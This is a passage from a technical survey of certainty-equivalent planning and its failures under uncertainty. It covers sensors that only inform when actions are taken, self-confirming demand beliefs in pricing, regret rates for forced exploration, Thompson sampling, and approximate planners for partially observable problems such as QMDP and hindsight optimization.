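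Sattar and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever the certainty-equivalent action makes $C_0+C_1u$ zero and the sensor's error is small enough. They also prove that, before the last decision, the optimal policy for these systems is generally not a linear function of the mean plus a constant. The certainty-equivalent action is close to optimal when it is far from the action that blinds the sensor.

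Even with more steps, the boat's pilot never recovers. When the mean is zero, the pilot makes no shift, so the reading is empty and the mean stays at zero. The result is the same as turn-off, although the pilot isn't being cautious, since the variance plays no part in the choice. Sattar and colleagues had to draw the initial estimate at random in their simulations to avoid this case.

Starting from a random estimate didn't always prevent the problem. In one simulated system with a position and a velocity, the sensor's signal grew stronger with the force applied. Over 50 runs of 100 steps, the certainty-equivalent controller generally had higher costs than it did with an ordinary sensor. Its inputs shrank towards zero near the end of each run, and its estimation error grew. Sattar and colleagues show that the variance stays bounded under any policy if the sensor has a part that no action can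 cancel, and that part alone is enough to track the whole state. On the boat, a second position sensor that works whatever the pilot does would be enough.

*Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains the failure in similar terms and proposes a planner that includes future variance in its objective. But neither paper establishes how the loss from certainty equivalence grows as the run gets longer.

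### A loss that grows with the length of the run

Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, answer this for a system with one state variable:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=u_tCx_t+z_t$$

The cost is quadratic, and $A$ is between −1 and 1, so the state doesn't diverge if the controller does nothing. Without informative readings, the variance of the belief stays at a fixed level $\Sigma$. The sensor's error has variance $\sigma^2$.

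They compare the optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent policy with an *open-loop* plan, the best sequence of actions that the controller can fix in advance, ignoring every reading. In the ordinary LQG problem, using the readings saves an amount that grows in proportion to the number of steps. Certainty equivalence captures all of that saving in the ordinary problem, but may capture almost none with bilinear observations.

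The reason lies in how the estimate changes. If the belief has mean $\hat x_t$ and variance $\Sigma_t$, the reading that follows action $u_t$ lowers the next variance by

$$F=\frac{A^2C^2\Sigma_t^2u_t^2}{\sigma^2+C^2\Sigma_tu_t^2}$$

The reading also moves the mean by a random amount whose variance is $F$, so the expected square of the next mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat x_{t+1}^2]=(A\hat x_t+Bu_t)^2+F$$

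The certainty-equivalent action is $u_t=K\hat x_t$, where $K$ is the full-information gain. Without any surprise in the reading, this action would multiply the mean by $D=A+BK$. When the mean is close to zero and the variance is close to $\Sigma$, the denominator of $F$ is close to $\sigma^2$. Substituting the action into the two formulas then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat x_{t+1}^2]\approx(D^2+q)\,\hat x_t^2,\qquad q=\frac{A^2K^2C^2\Sigma^2}{\sigma^2}$$

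Maynard-Zhang and colleagues call $q$ the information strength (this $q$ is unrelated to the cost weight $q$ in the boat problem). It measures how strongly the readings from certainty-equivalent actions push the estimate away from zero, and it increases with sensor accuracy.

If $D^2+q$ is below 1, the estimate shrinks towards zero on average. Smaller estimates lead to smaller actions, which produce weaker readings. The expected benefit from each reading shrinks geometrically, so the total stays below a fixed limit however long the run is. Meanwhile, shocks keep moving the true state, and the controller does almost nothing to correct it.

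In the system that Maynard-Zhang and colleagues simulated, $A=0.8$ and $B$, $C$, the cost weights and the shock variance are all 1. The gain $K$ is then about −0.46, $D$ is about 0.34 and $\Sigma$ is about 2.8. With $q=0.5$ (a sensor error variance of about 2.1), $D^2+q$ is 0.61. Over ten steps, all far from the end of the run, the expected square of the estimate falls to less than 1% of its starting value.

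### Four thresholds

Maynard-Zhang and colleagues find four values of $q$ at which their guarantees change. The table gives these values for the simulated system. Savings are measured against the open-loop plan. A "bounded" saving stays below a fixed limit, while a "growing" one increases at least in proportion to the number of steps.

| Information strength | Saving of the optimal policy | Saving of certainty equivalence |
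|---|---|---|
| Below $q_1\approx0.08$ | bounded | bounded |
| Between $q_1$ and $q_2\approx0.22$ | not settled | bounded |
| Between $q_2$ and $q_3\approx0.89$ | growing | bounded |
| Between $q_3$ and $q_4\approx3.45$ | growing | not settled |
| Above $q_4$ | growing | growing |

Below $q_1$ the sensor is so poor that any action strong enough to produce a useful reading adds more to the total cost than the reading can save. In the simulated system, no policy can then lower the total cost by more than about 1.4, whether the run lasts a hundred steps or a million. Every policy, including certainty equivalence, performs badly here.

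The important row is the one between $q_2$ and $q_3$, where the readings are worth taking and the optimal policy's saving grows with the length of the run. The saving from certainty equivalence doesn't grow, so the gap between the two grows without limit. The gap per step stays bounded, unlike in the inspection example, because the variance of the belief can't rise above $\Sigma$.

The third threshold is $q_3=1-D^2$, the point at which $D^2+q$ reaches 1. It might seem that certainty equivalence should start to work just above it, because the expected square of the estimate then grows when the estimate is small. But each step multiplies the estimate by a random factor. A few runs with very large estimates can keep the average up while the estimate fades in most runs. For their guarantee, Maynard-Zhang and colleagues therefore needed the expected logarithm of the squared factor to be positive,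 which holds when

$$q>q_4=2e^{\gamma_E}-D^2$$

where $\gamma_E\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. This guarantee also requires a starting mean other than zero and $D\ne0$. If the starting mean is zero, the certainty-equivalent controller never acts, whatever the value of $q$, and its policy is identical to the open-loop plan.

Certainty equivalence never does worse than the open-loop plan in this model. Maynard-Zhang and colleagues show that any policy's saving is the sum, over all steps, of the benefit from lower variance minus a penalty for departing from the certainty-equivalent action. For certainty equivalence, the penalty is zero and the benefit can't be negative. To save more, a policy has to accept some penalty in exchange for better readings.

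### A policy that probes

Computing the optimal policy is too hard, so Maynard-Zhang and colleagues prove their result with a simpler one. Their policy takes the certainty-equivalent action on most steps. It probes by adding a fixed amount $a$ to that action when the estimate is close to zero, the variance is close to $\Sigma$ and it has not probed recently. It stops probing shortly before the end of the run, when there is too little time left to use the information. The optimal policy does at least as well as this one, so if this policy produces a growing saving, the optimal policy does too.

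The proof has to show that a probe pays for itself. Suppose the estimate is zero and the variance is $\Sigma$. A small probe has a cost proportional to $a^2$, and the expected benefit is also proportional to $a^2$, so whether it pays doesn't depend on its exact size. The benefit comes in two parts. The probe's own reading lowers the variance, and some of that reduction lasts into later steps. The probe also moves the estimate away from zero, so the certainty-equivalent actions that follow are no longer zero and produce readings of their own. For $q$ below $q_3$, the total benefit per unit of cost approaches

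$$\frac{q}{1-A^2}+\frac{q}{1-A^2}\cdot\frac{q+(A-D)^2}{1-q-D^2}$$

as the probe becomes small and the time after it becomes long. The first term is the return from the probe's own reading, and the second is the return from all the readings that follow.

In the simulated system with $q=0.5$, the probe's own reading returns about 1.4 times the cost of the probe, and the later readings return another 2.6 times. With $q=0.3$, the first reading returns only 0.83 times the cost, so the probe would be a mistake if nothing followed it. The later readings add about 0.73, which makes it worthwhile. The total exceeds 1 exactly when

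$$q>q_2=\frac{(1-A^2)(1-D^2)}{2(1-AD)}$$

Between probes, the policy gains either because the estimate is large enough to make its ordinary actions informative or because it still has information from earlier readings. Its average saving per step therefore stays above some positive amount, so the total saving grows with the length of the run.

Maynard-Zhang and colleagues tested the policy in 2,000 simulated runs for each setting. They chose the details by hand: a probe of 0.25, at least five steps between probes, and a trigger when the square of the estimate and the shortfall in the variance were both at most 0.03. In runs of 800 steps, probing began to beat the open-loop plan at about $q_2$, and certainty equivalence only at about $q_4$. For very small $q$ the probes did more harm than good, and for large $q$ the two policies performed about equally well. When they fixed $q$ at 0.5 and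 lengthened the runs, the saving from certainty equivalence levelled off but the saving from probing kept rising. At $q=4$ both kept rising.

Nobody computed the optimum, so these simulations don't show how close the probing policy comes to it. The theorems assume that the controller knows $A$, $B$, $C$ and the noise variances, and they cover only one state variable. A simulation with three state variables and three inputs gave the same pattern, in which probing became worthwhile at a lower information strength than certainty equivalence did, but the four thresholds aren't guaranteed to apply there.

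## When the unknown is a parameter of the model

Outside simulations, an engineer may not know $A$, $B$ or $C$ either. A planner can treat an unknown constant as a hidden part of the state that no action changes. If $s$ is the visible state and $\theta$ the constant, the full state is the pair $(s,\theta)$. Examples of such constants include the slope of a demand curve, the probability that a machine jams, Brainard's multiplier and the $\theta$ in $y=\theta u+e$.

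In the full-information problem, the planner knows $\theta$. A planner who fits a model to data and then acts as if the fit were true is therefore doing certainty-equivalent planning, with the fitted value as the estimate. *An Online Learning Approach to Buying and Selling Demand Response* (2017) notes that pricing researchers often call such a policy "myopic", while control theorists call it certainty equivalent.

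The boat's offset changes at every step, so an old error about it soon stops mattering. But an error about a constant affects every decision until new data correct it, and whether the planner gets those data may depend on its actions.

### A price that confirms a wrong belief

Suppose a shop sells $10-p$ units a day at price $p$. Its revenue is $p(10-p)$, so the best price is 5 and the best revenue is 25. But the seller believes that demand is $16-4p$. Under that belief the best price is 2, and the seller expects to sell 8 units a day. True demand at that price is also 8, so sales match the forecast every day, even though the seller earns 16 a day instead of 25.

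The two demand curves cross at a price of 2, so the seller can't tell from sales at that price which curve is correct. At a price of 3, the seller would expect to sell 4 units for a revenue of 12, so testing that price appears to cost 4 in revenue. The seller would actually sell 7 units, for a revenue of 21.

Many other wrong beliefs are also self-confirming. A seller who believes that demand is $a-bp$ charges $a/(2b)$ and expects to sell $a/2$ units. This forecast is correct whenever $a=20b/(1+b)$, and the price is then $10/(1+b)$. With $b=0.25$ and $a=4$, for example, the seller charges 8, sells 2 units as predicted and again earns 16. Every price between 0 and 10 is optimal under one of these self-confirming beliefs, but only the belief with $b=1$ is true.

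If the seller is unsure about $a$ and $b$, expected revenue at price $p$ is $p(\bar a-\bar b p)$, where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the means. The certainty-equivalent price therefore maximizes today's expected revenue, however widely the belief is spread, so more caution would not help. The loss comes entirely from the seller's failure to learn, which researchers call *incomplete learning*.

### How a seller gets stuck

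The shop's seller started with a belief that happened to confirm itself, but sellers and controllers that start with other beliefs can also get stuck. T. L. Lai and Herbert Robbins showed this in 1982 for a controller that fits a straight line to its past inputs and outputs, then uses the line to choose the input that should hit a target. When inputs must stay within a range, a few unlucky early readings can push the input to one end of the range, where it may stay forever.

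Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2012) studied a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct. Suppose these are $10-p$ and $18-3p$, with best prices of 5 and 3. The curves cross at a price of 4, where both give sales of 6. If the seller assigns probability 0.75 to the first curve, the mean curve is $12-1.5p$, and its best price is 4. The seller learns nothing from sales at that price, so neither the belief nor the price changes. Charging 4 loses 1 a day in revenue if the first curve is correct and 3 if the second is, or 1.5 on average. Harrison and colleagues showed that a seller who updates by Bayes' rule and always charges the best price for the current belief can converge to such an uninformative price.

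Some rules that include the value of information have the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Bidding in Truckload Markets* (2018) analyses the knowledge gradient, a rule that accounts for how much the next observation should improve later decisions. This rule can also select the uninformative bid at some belief between two candidate models.

With a continuous range of demand curves, it might seem that a seller whose price responds to every change in the estimates would keep experimenting by accident. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, proved that the opposite usually happens. In their model a decision-maker chooses $x$, observes $y=\alpha+\beta x+\varepsilon$ with noise of variance 1, and updates a Gaussian belief about $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Let $D$ be the gap between the current action and the average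 of past actions, and let $V$ be one over the variance of the belief about the slope $\beta$. Each observation adds about $D^2$ to $V$, so the decision-maker can learn the slope completely only if the actions keep varying enough. If the action depends on the estimated slope and responds to it with strength $c$, then after many observations

$$D_{t+1}\approx\Big(1+\frac{c\,\varepsilon_{t+1}}{V_t}\Big)D_t$$

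A small gap gives weak evidence about the slope, so the revision is small and the next gap is small too. The factor in brackets averages 1, but for small $c/V$ the logarithm of its size has a negative average, so the gap shrinks on a typical path. Kaji and colleagues proved that it shrinks fast enough to keep $V$ finite. In their pricing example, the estimated slope converges to a wrong value with probability one for almost every true demand curve.

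They also simulated 2,000 advertisers with the same prior, whose mean equaled the true parameter values. The advertisers differed only in the random shocks to their sales. After 5,000 periods their slope estimates had essentially stopped changing. About 56% overestimated their baseline sales and so underestimated the return on advertising, and the other 44% made the opposite mistake.

In another example, a central bank learns how its policy affects inflation. A certainty-equivalent bank and a more cautious one both fail to learn the effect, so caution isn't the cause. The exception is a rule that sets the predicted outcome exactly equal to a target. If a change in the estimates leaves the predicted outcome at the current action unchanged, this rule keeps the same action, so the feedback that shrinks the gap is missing. A planner that uses this rule and starts with a belief concentrated near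 the truth can learn the slope with probability close to one.

The theorem shows that the slope will be wrong but gives no minimum size for the error. With a slope of 1.1 instead of 1, the shop's seller charges 4.76 and loses less than 0.06 a day out of 25.

### Forcing the price to vary

The standard remedy is to force the price to vary. Harrison and colleagues consider two candidate curves and keep the price at least a set distance from the price at which the curves cross. Under one further assumption, the total expected loss then stays below a fixed limit however long the shop trades. Den Boer and Zwart (2014) forbid prices in an interval around the average of past prices and shrink the interval as data accumulate.

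The shop example shows how large the forced changes should be. The shop's daily loss is the squared distance of the price from 5. Suppose that on day $t$ the seller moves the price up or down by $t^{-1/4}$ from the one that looks best. These moves cost $1/\sqrt t$ on day $t$, or about $2\sqrt T$ over $T$ days. If daily sales have a noise variance of 1, the variance of the slope estimate falls to about $1/(2\sqrt t)$. When the estimate is close to the true slope, an error in it produces an error 2.5 times as large in the price, so the remaining error costs about $6.25/(2\sqrt t)$ on day $t$ and $6.25\sqrt T$ in total. Together the two losses come to about $8.25\sqrt T$, or 825 over 10,000 days, compared with 90,000 for the seller who stays at a price of 2.

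Much larger price changes would cost more than they saved, and much smaller ones would leave the slope too uncertain. *Regret* is the total loss compared with a seller who knows the demand curve. Keskin and Zeevi (2014) proved that the lowest achievable regret grows as $\sqrt T$ when the seller knows nothing about a linear demand curve. It grows only as $\log T$ if the seller already knows the expected demand at one price, because sales at any other price then give the slope.

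*Learning to Price Vehicle Service with Unknown Demand* (2020) compares such policies in a simulated transport network. The myopic policy ended with a worse estimate of demand than a policy that guessed the demand at random, but it still earned more because it estimated demand well on a few of the network's links. Adding offsets to the myopic prices made the estimate about as good as that of the paper's proposed policy.

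### Optimal experimenters can stay wrong too

Forced variation eventually identifies the demand curve, but a seller who discounts future revenue may not gain from knowing it exactly. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) considers decision-makers who choose their experiments optimally. It proves that for any discount factor below 1, and for almost all parameters that meet mild regularity conditions, every optimal policy converges to a wrong slope with probability one.

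Experiments become less worthwhile as the belief narrows. Once the belief is concentrated, a small departure from the best-looking action lowers expected reward in proportion to the square of the departure, and the value of the resulting information is also second order. With discounting, the optimal policy still experiments, but too little for the total information to grow without limit. A planner that maximizes only its long-run average reward can keep experimenting, provided that the total reward lost grows more slowly than the number of steps.

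Incomplete learning is therefore not enough to show that a planner is irrational. A better test is whether another experiment would have been worth its cost. The seller with two candidate curves can try a price of 5 for a day. This lowers that day's expected revenue from 24 to 22.5, but predicted sales at that price are 5 under one curve and 3 under the other. If the noise is small compared with that difference, one trial almost settles which curve is right, and knowing this raises expected revenue by 1.5 on every later day. A seller who cares about next week is then making a mistake by still charging 4. But if the seller has settled on a slope of 1.1 and could gain less than 0.06 a day, stopping may be right.

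Kaji and colleagues illustrate the result with simulated sellers facing demand of $1-p$. They used a discount factor of 0.6, so the sellers cared little about revenue more than a few periods away, and they started each group with a fairly confident wrong belief. After 1,000 periods, the median estimates of the slope were −1.57 in one group and −0.66 in the other, compared with a true slope of −1. If these beliefs match the sellers' own sales, the corresponding prices are about 0.39 and 0.60, and each earns within 5% of the best revenue despite the large error in the slope.

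### Linear systems with quadratic costs

Certainty equivalence does much better when the unknowns are the coefficients of a linear system with a quadratic cost. Suppose the boat's pilot can see the offset but doesn't know how strongly the boat responds to a command. The true response is 1 metre for each metre commanded, and the pilot's estimate is 1.1. On a long voyage the pilot will command shifts of 59% of the offset instead of the optimal 62%, which raises the average cost by only 0.0045, from 3.24. With an estimate of 1.2, the increase is 0.017. Doubling the error roughly quadruples the increase because the cost curve is smooth and close to a parabola near its minimum.

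Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved a general version of this. If the estimates of the matrices $A$ and $B$ are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the extra cost per step is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. Dean and colleagues had earlier designed a robust controller that allows for errors in the model, but the bound on its extra cost is proportional to $\varepsilon$. With $N$ samples the estimation error typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, so the bound shrinks as $1/N$ for certainty equivalence and as $1/\sqrt N$ for the robust controller. Mania and colleagues also proved the quadratic rate for LQG problems, where the controller has to estimate the state as well as the model.

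These guarantees hold only when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, and certainty equivalence needs a much smaller $\varepsilon$ than the robust controller. If the boat moved four times as far as the pilot believed, a command to cancel 62% of a 1-metre offset would leave it 1.47 metres away on the other side. Each further correction would overshoot by more, without limit. The robust controller is therefore the safer choice when the model has moderate errors.

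A pilot who has to learn while steering faces the same difficulty as the seller. If the pilot always commands 62% of the offset, the pilot learns only that 38% of it remains, on average, after each step. A boat that responds twice as strongly, and whose offset would grow by 62% per step if left alone, would produce the same data, but the best command for it is 70% of the offset.

Adding random noise to the commands distinguishes the two boats. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) studies a controller that refits its model at intervals, applies the certainty-equivalent gain and adds noise to every input. Mania and colleagues had already shown that if the variance of the noise falls as $1/\sqrt t$, the regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, by the same balance as in the shop. This rate depends on the loss being quadratic in the error. With a guarantee that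 is only linear in the error, the best balance gives $T^{2/3}$. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the regret is 1,000 at the first rate and 10,000 at the second.

Simchowitz and Foster proved that no algorithm can improve on the square-root rate in general, refuting a conjecture that logarithmic regret was possible. With $d_x$ state variables and $d_u$ inputs, the best achievable regret grows as $\sqrt{d_u^2d_xT}$, up to logarithmic factors, and certainty equivalence with added noise attains it. The noise can be undirected, meaning that it doesn't target what the controller is most unsure about, because the system's own shocks already move the state in many directions. The added noise has to resolve only the combinations of parameters that can't be determined from data collected under the steering rule alone. Simchowitz and Foster note that in reinforcement learning in general, undirected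 exploration can take time that grows exponentially with the horizon.

### Planning with the average model

In reinforcement learning, the transition probabilities of a finite MDP are often unknown. A planner can average each probability over its belief and solve the resulting MDP, which researchers call the *posterior-mean model*. For example, if every success rate was equally likely at first and an action has reached the goal in three of four attempts, its mean probability of success is two thirds.

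The posterior-mean model gives the right probability of success for the next attempt but not for a series of attempts. Suppose a bridge is either sound or broken, with equal odds, and a robot has to cross it twice. The true probability of two successful crossings is 0.5. The model treats the crossings as independent, each with a 0.5 chance of success, so it puts the probability of both at 0.25. A planner that uses the model therefore can't take into account that the result of the first crossing predicts the result of the second.

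Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, describe what certainty-equivalent planning leaves out. A Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP) is an MDP whose state combines the physical state with everything the agent has observed. A policy for it is a complete learning algorithm, and the best policy accounts for what the agent will learn later. Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a BAMDP state into two parts. The *value of opportunity* is what the physical state would be worth to an optimal agent that still had its initial beliefs. The *value of information* is the extra return an optimal agent can get from that state because of what it has observed.

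In one of their examples, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where each meal gives a reward of 21. Moving to a neighbouring bush gives a reward of −5, and there is a 10% chance that the bush is a better source of food. Suppose a good bush gives 50 per meal, a bad one gives nothing, and the return trip also gives −5. In the posterior-mean model, a meal on the bush is worth 5, so the caterpillar stays on the weed. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying is worth 2,100. Trying one meal on the bush and returning if there is no food is worth about 2,319, because the caterpillar loses reward on a bad bush only once but benefits from a good one for life. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 210 and exploring about 174, so even an optimal planner would stay on the weed and never learn whether the bush is good.

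Lidayan and colleagues argue that commonly used reinforcement learning algorithms don't inherently account for the value of information, and that this is why programmers so often add bonuses for novel observations or varied actions. Like epistemic value, such a bonus can reward useless information. For example, an agent rewarded for observations it can't predict may sit in front of a television that flips channels at random. To avoid this, Lidayan and colleagues assign a score $\phi$ to each history and add a bonus of $\gamma\phi(h')-\phi(h)$ when the history grows from $h$ to $h'$. Over a lifetime the discounted bonuses sum to a constant, so they can't change which learning algorithm is best.

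Their experiments support the argument only in part, because they show that learning algorithms can also overvalue information. In a problem with 100 levers, one of which gave a reward, a bonus for trying new levers made a standard algorithm try more of them on average. But in a problem with two levers and ten pulls, a system that was learning how to explore tried both levers too often at first. Its designers improved it by rewarding it for staying with the first lever that gave a reward.

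### When a florist stops advertising

*Learning to bid and bundle* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests the posterior-mean model in a simulation of an online florist. In each period the florist bids for search advertising and sets a discount on a bouquet sold with a vase. The florist doesn't know how strongly clicks respond to the bid or how much shoppers will pay, and learns both over repeated seasons. Some visitors arrive without advertising, but only a positive bid gives information about paid clicks. The certainty-equivalent planner solves each season's problem using the average click curve and the average choice probabilities under its current belief.

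In a strong market this planner did better than every other learning policy that started with the same information. Over 500 seasons it lost a total of \$11.40 compared with a florist who knew the market, while an agent that deliberately explored lost \$25.40. The best bid switches on and off as the stock and the remaining time change, so the planner's ordinary decisions kept producing useful data without losing extra money to exploration. Mohammadi cites a related result by den Boer and Zwart (2015) for a seller with a limited stock in each of many seasons. The best price varies with the remaining stock, so a slightly modified certainty-equivalent policy learns without much further experimentation.

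The planner failed when it started with a pessimistic belief. Mohammadi gave it a prior with probability 0.98 on a click curve that doesn't respond to any affordable bid, although clicks were cheap. The best bid under the average curve was zero, and a florist who never bids sees nothing that could correct the belief. The planner didn't bid once in 200 runs of 1,000 seasons. It lost about \$465 per season out of a possible \$826. Averaged over all the markets in the main test, where the prior was uniform, it lost \$74.00 over 500 seasons, compared with \$33.60 for the exploring agent.

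### Drawing a model instead of averaging

The exploring agent uses *posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling. It draws one model at random from its belief, acts as if that model were true, and later draws again. Like certainty equivalence, this requires only full-information solutions, which Mohammadi's agent computes in advance and looks up. But the agent acts on a random draw instead of the mean, so its actions vary more when its belief is more spread out.

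The seller with two candidate curves would start learning at once by drawing a curve from the belief each day and charging the best price for it. At first, the draw is $10-p$ with probability 0.75, which gives a price of 5, and otherwise $18-3p$, which gives a price of 3. The seller never charges 4, where both curves predict the same sales, so every day's sales give evidence about which curve is right. Under the initial belief, either price has an expected revenue of 22.5 a day, which is 1.5 less than at a price of 4. As the belief settles on one curve, the seller draws that curve more often and this loss disappears.

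How often the agent draws also affects how soon it first bids. In the florist's pessimistic case, a draw has a 2% chance of picking a responsive click curve, so an agent that draws once per season first bids after 50 seasons on average. An agent that draws in each of a season's 20 periods has a $1-0.98^{20}\approx0.33$ chance per season of picking one at least once, so it should first bid after about three seasons. The simulated averages were 50.9 and 2.9 seasons. The agent that drew every period lost \$2,004 over 1,000 seasons, about as much as the certainty-equivalent planner lost in the first five.

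For the version that draws once per season, Mohammadi applies a known bound under which expected regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of seasons. Here the bound is about \$660,000 over 500 seasons, far above the actual loss, which averaged \$109. Mohammadi knows of no comparable bound for the version that draws every period. Posterior sampling can also be hard to compute. Simchowitz and Foster note that it isn't computationally efficient for unknown linear systems with quadratic costs, whereas certainty equivalence with added noise is efficient for them.

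A posterior-sampling agent doesn't compare the reward it would lose by experimenting with the reward it would gain from the result. It takes only actions that would be best if some possible model were true. In the box game, looking is never best when the prize's location is known, so the agent never looks. It opens box −1 or box +1 at random, with an expected payoff of −5, although looking first would have earned 9.

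## Comparison with other ways of planning from a belief

To earn 9 in the box game, a planner has to choose its action based on the whole belief and account for how looking will change that belief. A certainty-equivalent planner does neither. The main alternatives do one or both, and most need more computation.

Several of these methods start from the full-information value of an action:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V(s')$$

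This is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ if the planner can see the state from the next step onwards. In the box game, $Q$ is 10 for opening the right box, −20 for opening a wrong one, 0 for leaving, 9.5 for waiting and 9 for looking. Each pass of Bellman's equation over the full-information problem takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ operations, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. With 5 actions and 100 states, that is about 50,000 operations.

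### Acting on the most likely state

The most-likely-state planner takes the action that maximises $Q(\hat s,a)$, where $\hat s$ is the mode of the belief. Once the full-information solution is stored, it only has to find the largest probability and look up an action. Like the mean-state planner, it treats one state as certain now and future states as fully observed.

MIT's *Partially observable MDPs* (2026), a set of lecture slides, calls acting on the most likely state a "very simple (bad) approximation", because the planner acts the same way whether that state has probability 0.51 or 0.99. In the tiger problem, a planner that is 51% sure where the tiger is will open the opposite door, for an expected reward of −43.9. It needs to be about 91% sure to break even. The slides add that the method is optimal in LQG problems, where the mode and the mean coincide.

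### QMDP and one step of doubt

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced QMDP, which uses every probability in the belief. It chooses the action with the highest average full-information value:

$$a=\arg\max_a\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

This takes $|A||S|$ multiplications per decision, or 500 in the case above. QMDP is exact when only one decision is left, because $Q$ is then the immediate reward. It therefore keeps the robot at the right distance from the cliff and finds the best action in the example based on Brainard's analysis.

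With more decisions left, QMDP in effect assumes that the state will become visible after the next action, whatever it is. In the box game at even odds, opening box −1 or +1 scores −5, leaving scores 0, looking scores 9 and waiting scores 9.5. The planner therefore waits, gets no new information, and faces the same choice again.

QMDP can gather information, although researchers often say it never does. In *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, a survey first published in 2000, Hauskrecht (2011) points out that QMDP may choose an investigative action even if a planner that could see the state never would. In the box game, QMDP looks when looking loses the least reward during the one step for which it assumes it will be uncertain. If the penalty for waiting were 1.5 instead of 0.5, waiting would score only 8.5, so QMDP would look and go on to earn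 9.

### Seeing the state one step late

Hauskrecht's fast informed bound is less optimistic about future knowledge. It replaces $Q$ with a value $F$ that satisfies

$$F(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_z\max_{a'}\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,z)\,F(s',a')$$

and then averages $F$ over the belief as QMDP averages $Q$. The maximum now comes before the sum over next states, so the planner has to choose its next action knowing the previous state and the latest observation, but without seeing the new state. Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, describe this as seeing every state with a delay of one step. With $|Z|$ observations, a pass takes on the order of $|A|^2|S|^2|Z|$ operations. With 5 actions, 100 states and 10 observations, that is 2.5 million.

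A guessing game from Krale and colleagues shows the effect of the delay. There are two equally likely states, and the agent earns 1 for naming the right one and 0 for naming the wrong one. It can also wait, which earns nothing and switches the state with probability 0.2. Its observations are never informative, so its best option is to guess immediately, with an expected reward of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.95, QMDP gives waiting a value of 0.95, because the value is calculated as if the next guess were certain to be right. The fast informed bound gives $0.8\times0.95=0.76$, calculated as if the agent would know only which state held before the possible switch. Both values exceed 0.5, so a planner that uses either method waits forever and earns nothing.

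Krale and colleagues extend the delay to two steps, which lowers the value to 0.61. That is still too high to make the planner guess. A more elaborate version of their bound gives the correct value of 0.5.

In the box game the prize never moves, so knowing the previous state is the same as knowing the current one. The fast informed bound therefore gives the same scores as QMDP, and the planner waits.

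### Planning with hindsight

Hindsight optimization also removes uncertainty about future shocks. The planner samples a state $s$ from its belief and a complete list $\omega$ of everything random that will happen later. For each possible first action, it then finds the best plan for that one sampled future, and it averages the results:

$$Q_{\text{hind}}(b,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s,\omega}\Big[\max_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\text{return}(s,\omega,a,a_1,a_2,\dots)\Big]$$

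Hindsight optimization requires solving only a deterministic problem for each sample, which is useful when there are too many states to solve the full-information problem. In practice, the terms "hindsight optimization" and "QMDP" overlap. In *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018) write a single equation for both, but note that QMDP gives the tighter bound.

Hindsight optimization and QMDP can choose differently when random shocks affect which action is best. The robot in the earlier example can take a ledge at a cost of 1, with a 10% chance of a fall that adds 50, or a detour at a cost of 3. In this variant, it must first choose between walking to the start of these two routes at no cost and taking a ferry straight to the goal at a cost of 2. If it walks, its best route is the detour. Hindsight optimization assumes that the robot will know about the gusts in advance,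 so that it can take the ledge nine times out of ten and the detour otherwise. Walking then has an average cost of 1.2, which is less than the ferry's, so the robot walks. QMDP leaves the gusts random and calculates a cost of 3 for walking, so the robot takes the ferry.

### Which values are bounds

An exact planner chooses what to do next after each observation, and its choice has to serve for every state that is still possible. The fast informed bound allows a separate choice for each current state, and QMDP allows one for each next state. The average of the full-information values, $\mathbb{E}[V(s)]$, allows even the first action to differ from state to state. Each extra freedom moves a maximum inside a sum. A sum of separate maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum, because the planner could always make the same choice in every case. Hauskrecht proves from this that

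$$V^*(b)\;\le\;V_{\text{FIB}}(b)\;\le\;V_{\text{QMDP}}(b)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[V(s)]$$

In the box game, the four values are 9, 9.5, 9.5 and 10.

The value at the mean, $V(m)$, has no fixed place in this ordering, because it depends on how $V$ curves between the states. In the box game it is 10, above the true value of 9, and for the mine it is 5, below the true value of 20.

An upper bound on the achievable value does not guarantee that a policy derived from it will perform well. The QMDP value of 9.5 is close to the true value of 9, yet the QMDP planner loses 0.5 at every step.

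### Expecting to learn nothing

Open-loop feedback goes to the other extreme. The planner finds the best fixed sequence of actions for its whole belief, on the assumption that no more observations will arrive:

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0\sim b\Big]$$

Open-loop feedback control plans as if it will receive no further observations. It carries out the first action, updates its belief with what it observes, and plans again. The "feedback" in the name refers to this replanning. Hauskrecht calls the problem without observations an unobservable MDP and shows that its value is a lower bound on $V^*(b)$, since a planner can always ignore its observations.

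Replanning can't make the expected return worse than the original fixed sequence's, because at each step the planner could keep the rest of its old plan. Mean-state planning has no such guarantee. In the box game, the best fixed sequence is to leave, which returns 0, while the mean-state planner gets −20.

The open-loop planner is cautious because it considers every state in which its action might be taken. But it assumes it will learn nothing, so it never gives up reward to gain information. With this planner, the technician would never inspect, and the pump's operator would leave the pump off permanently after the first jam.

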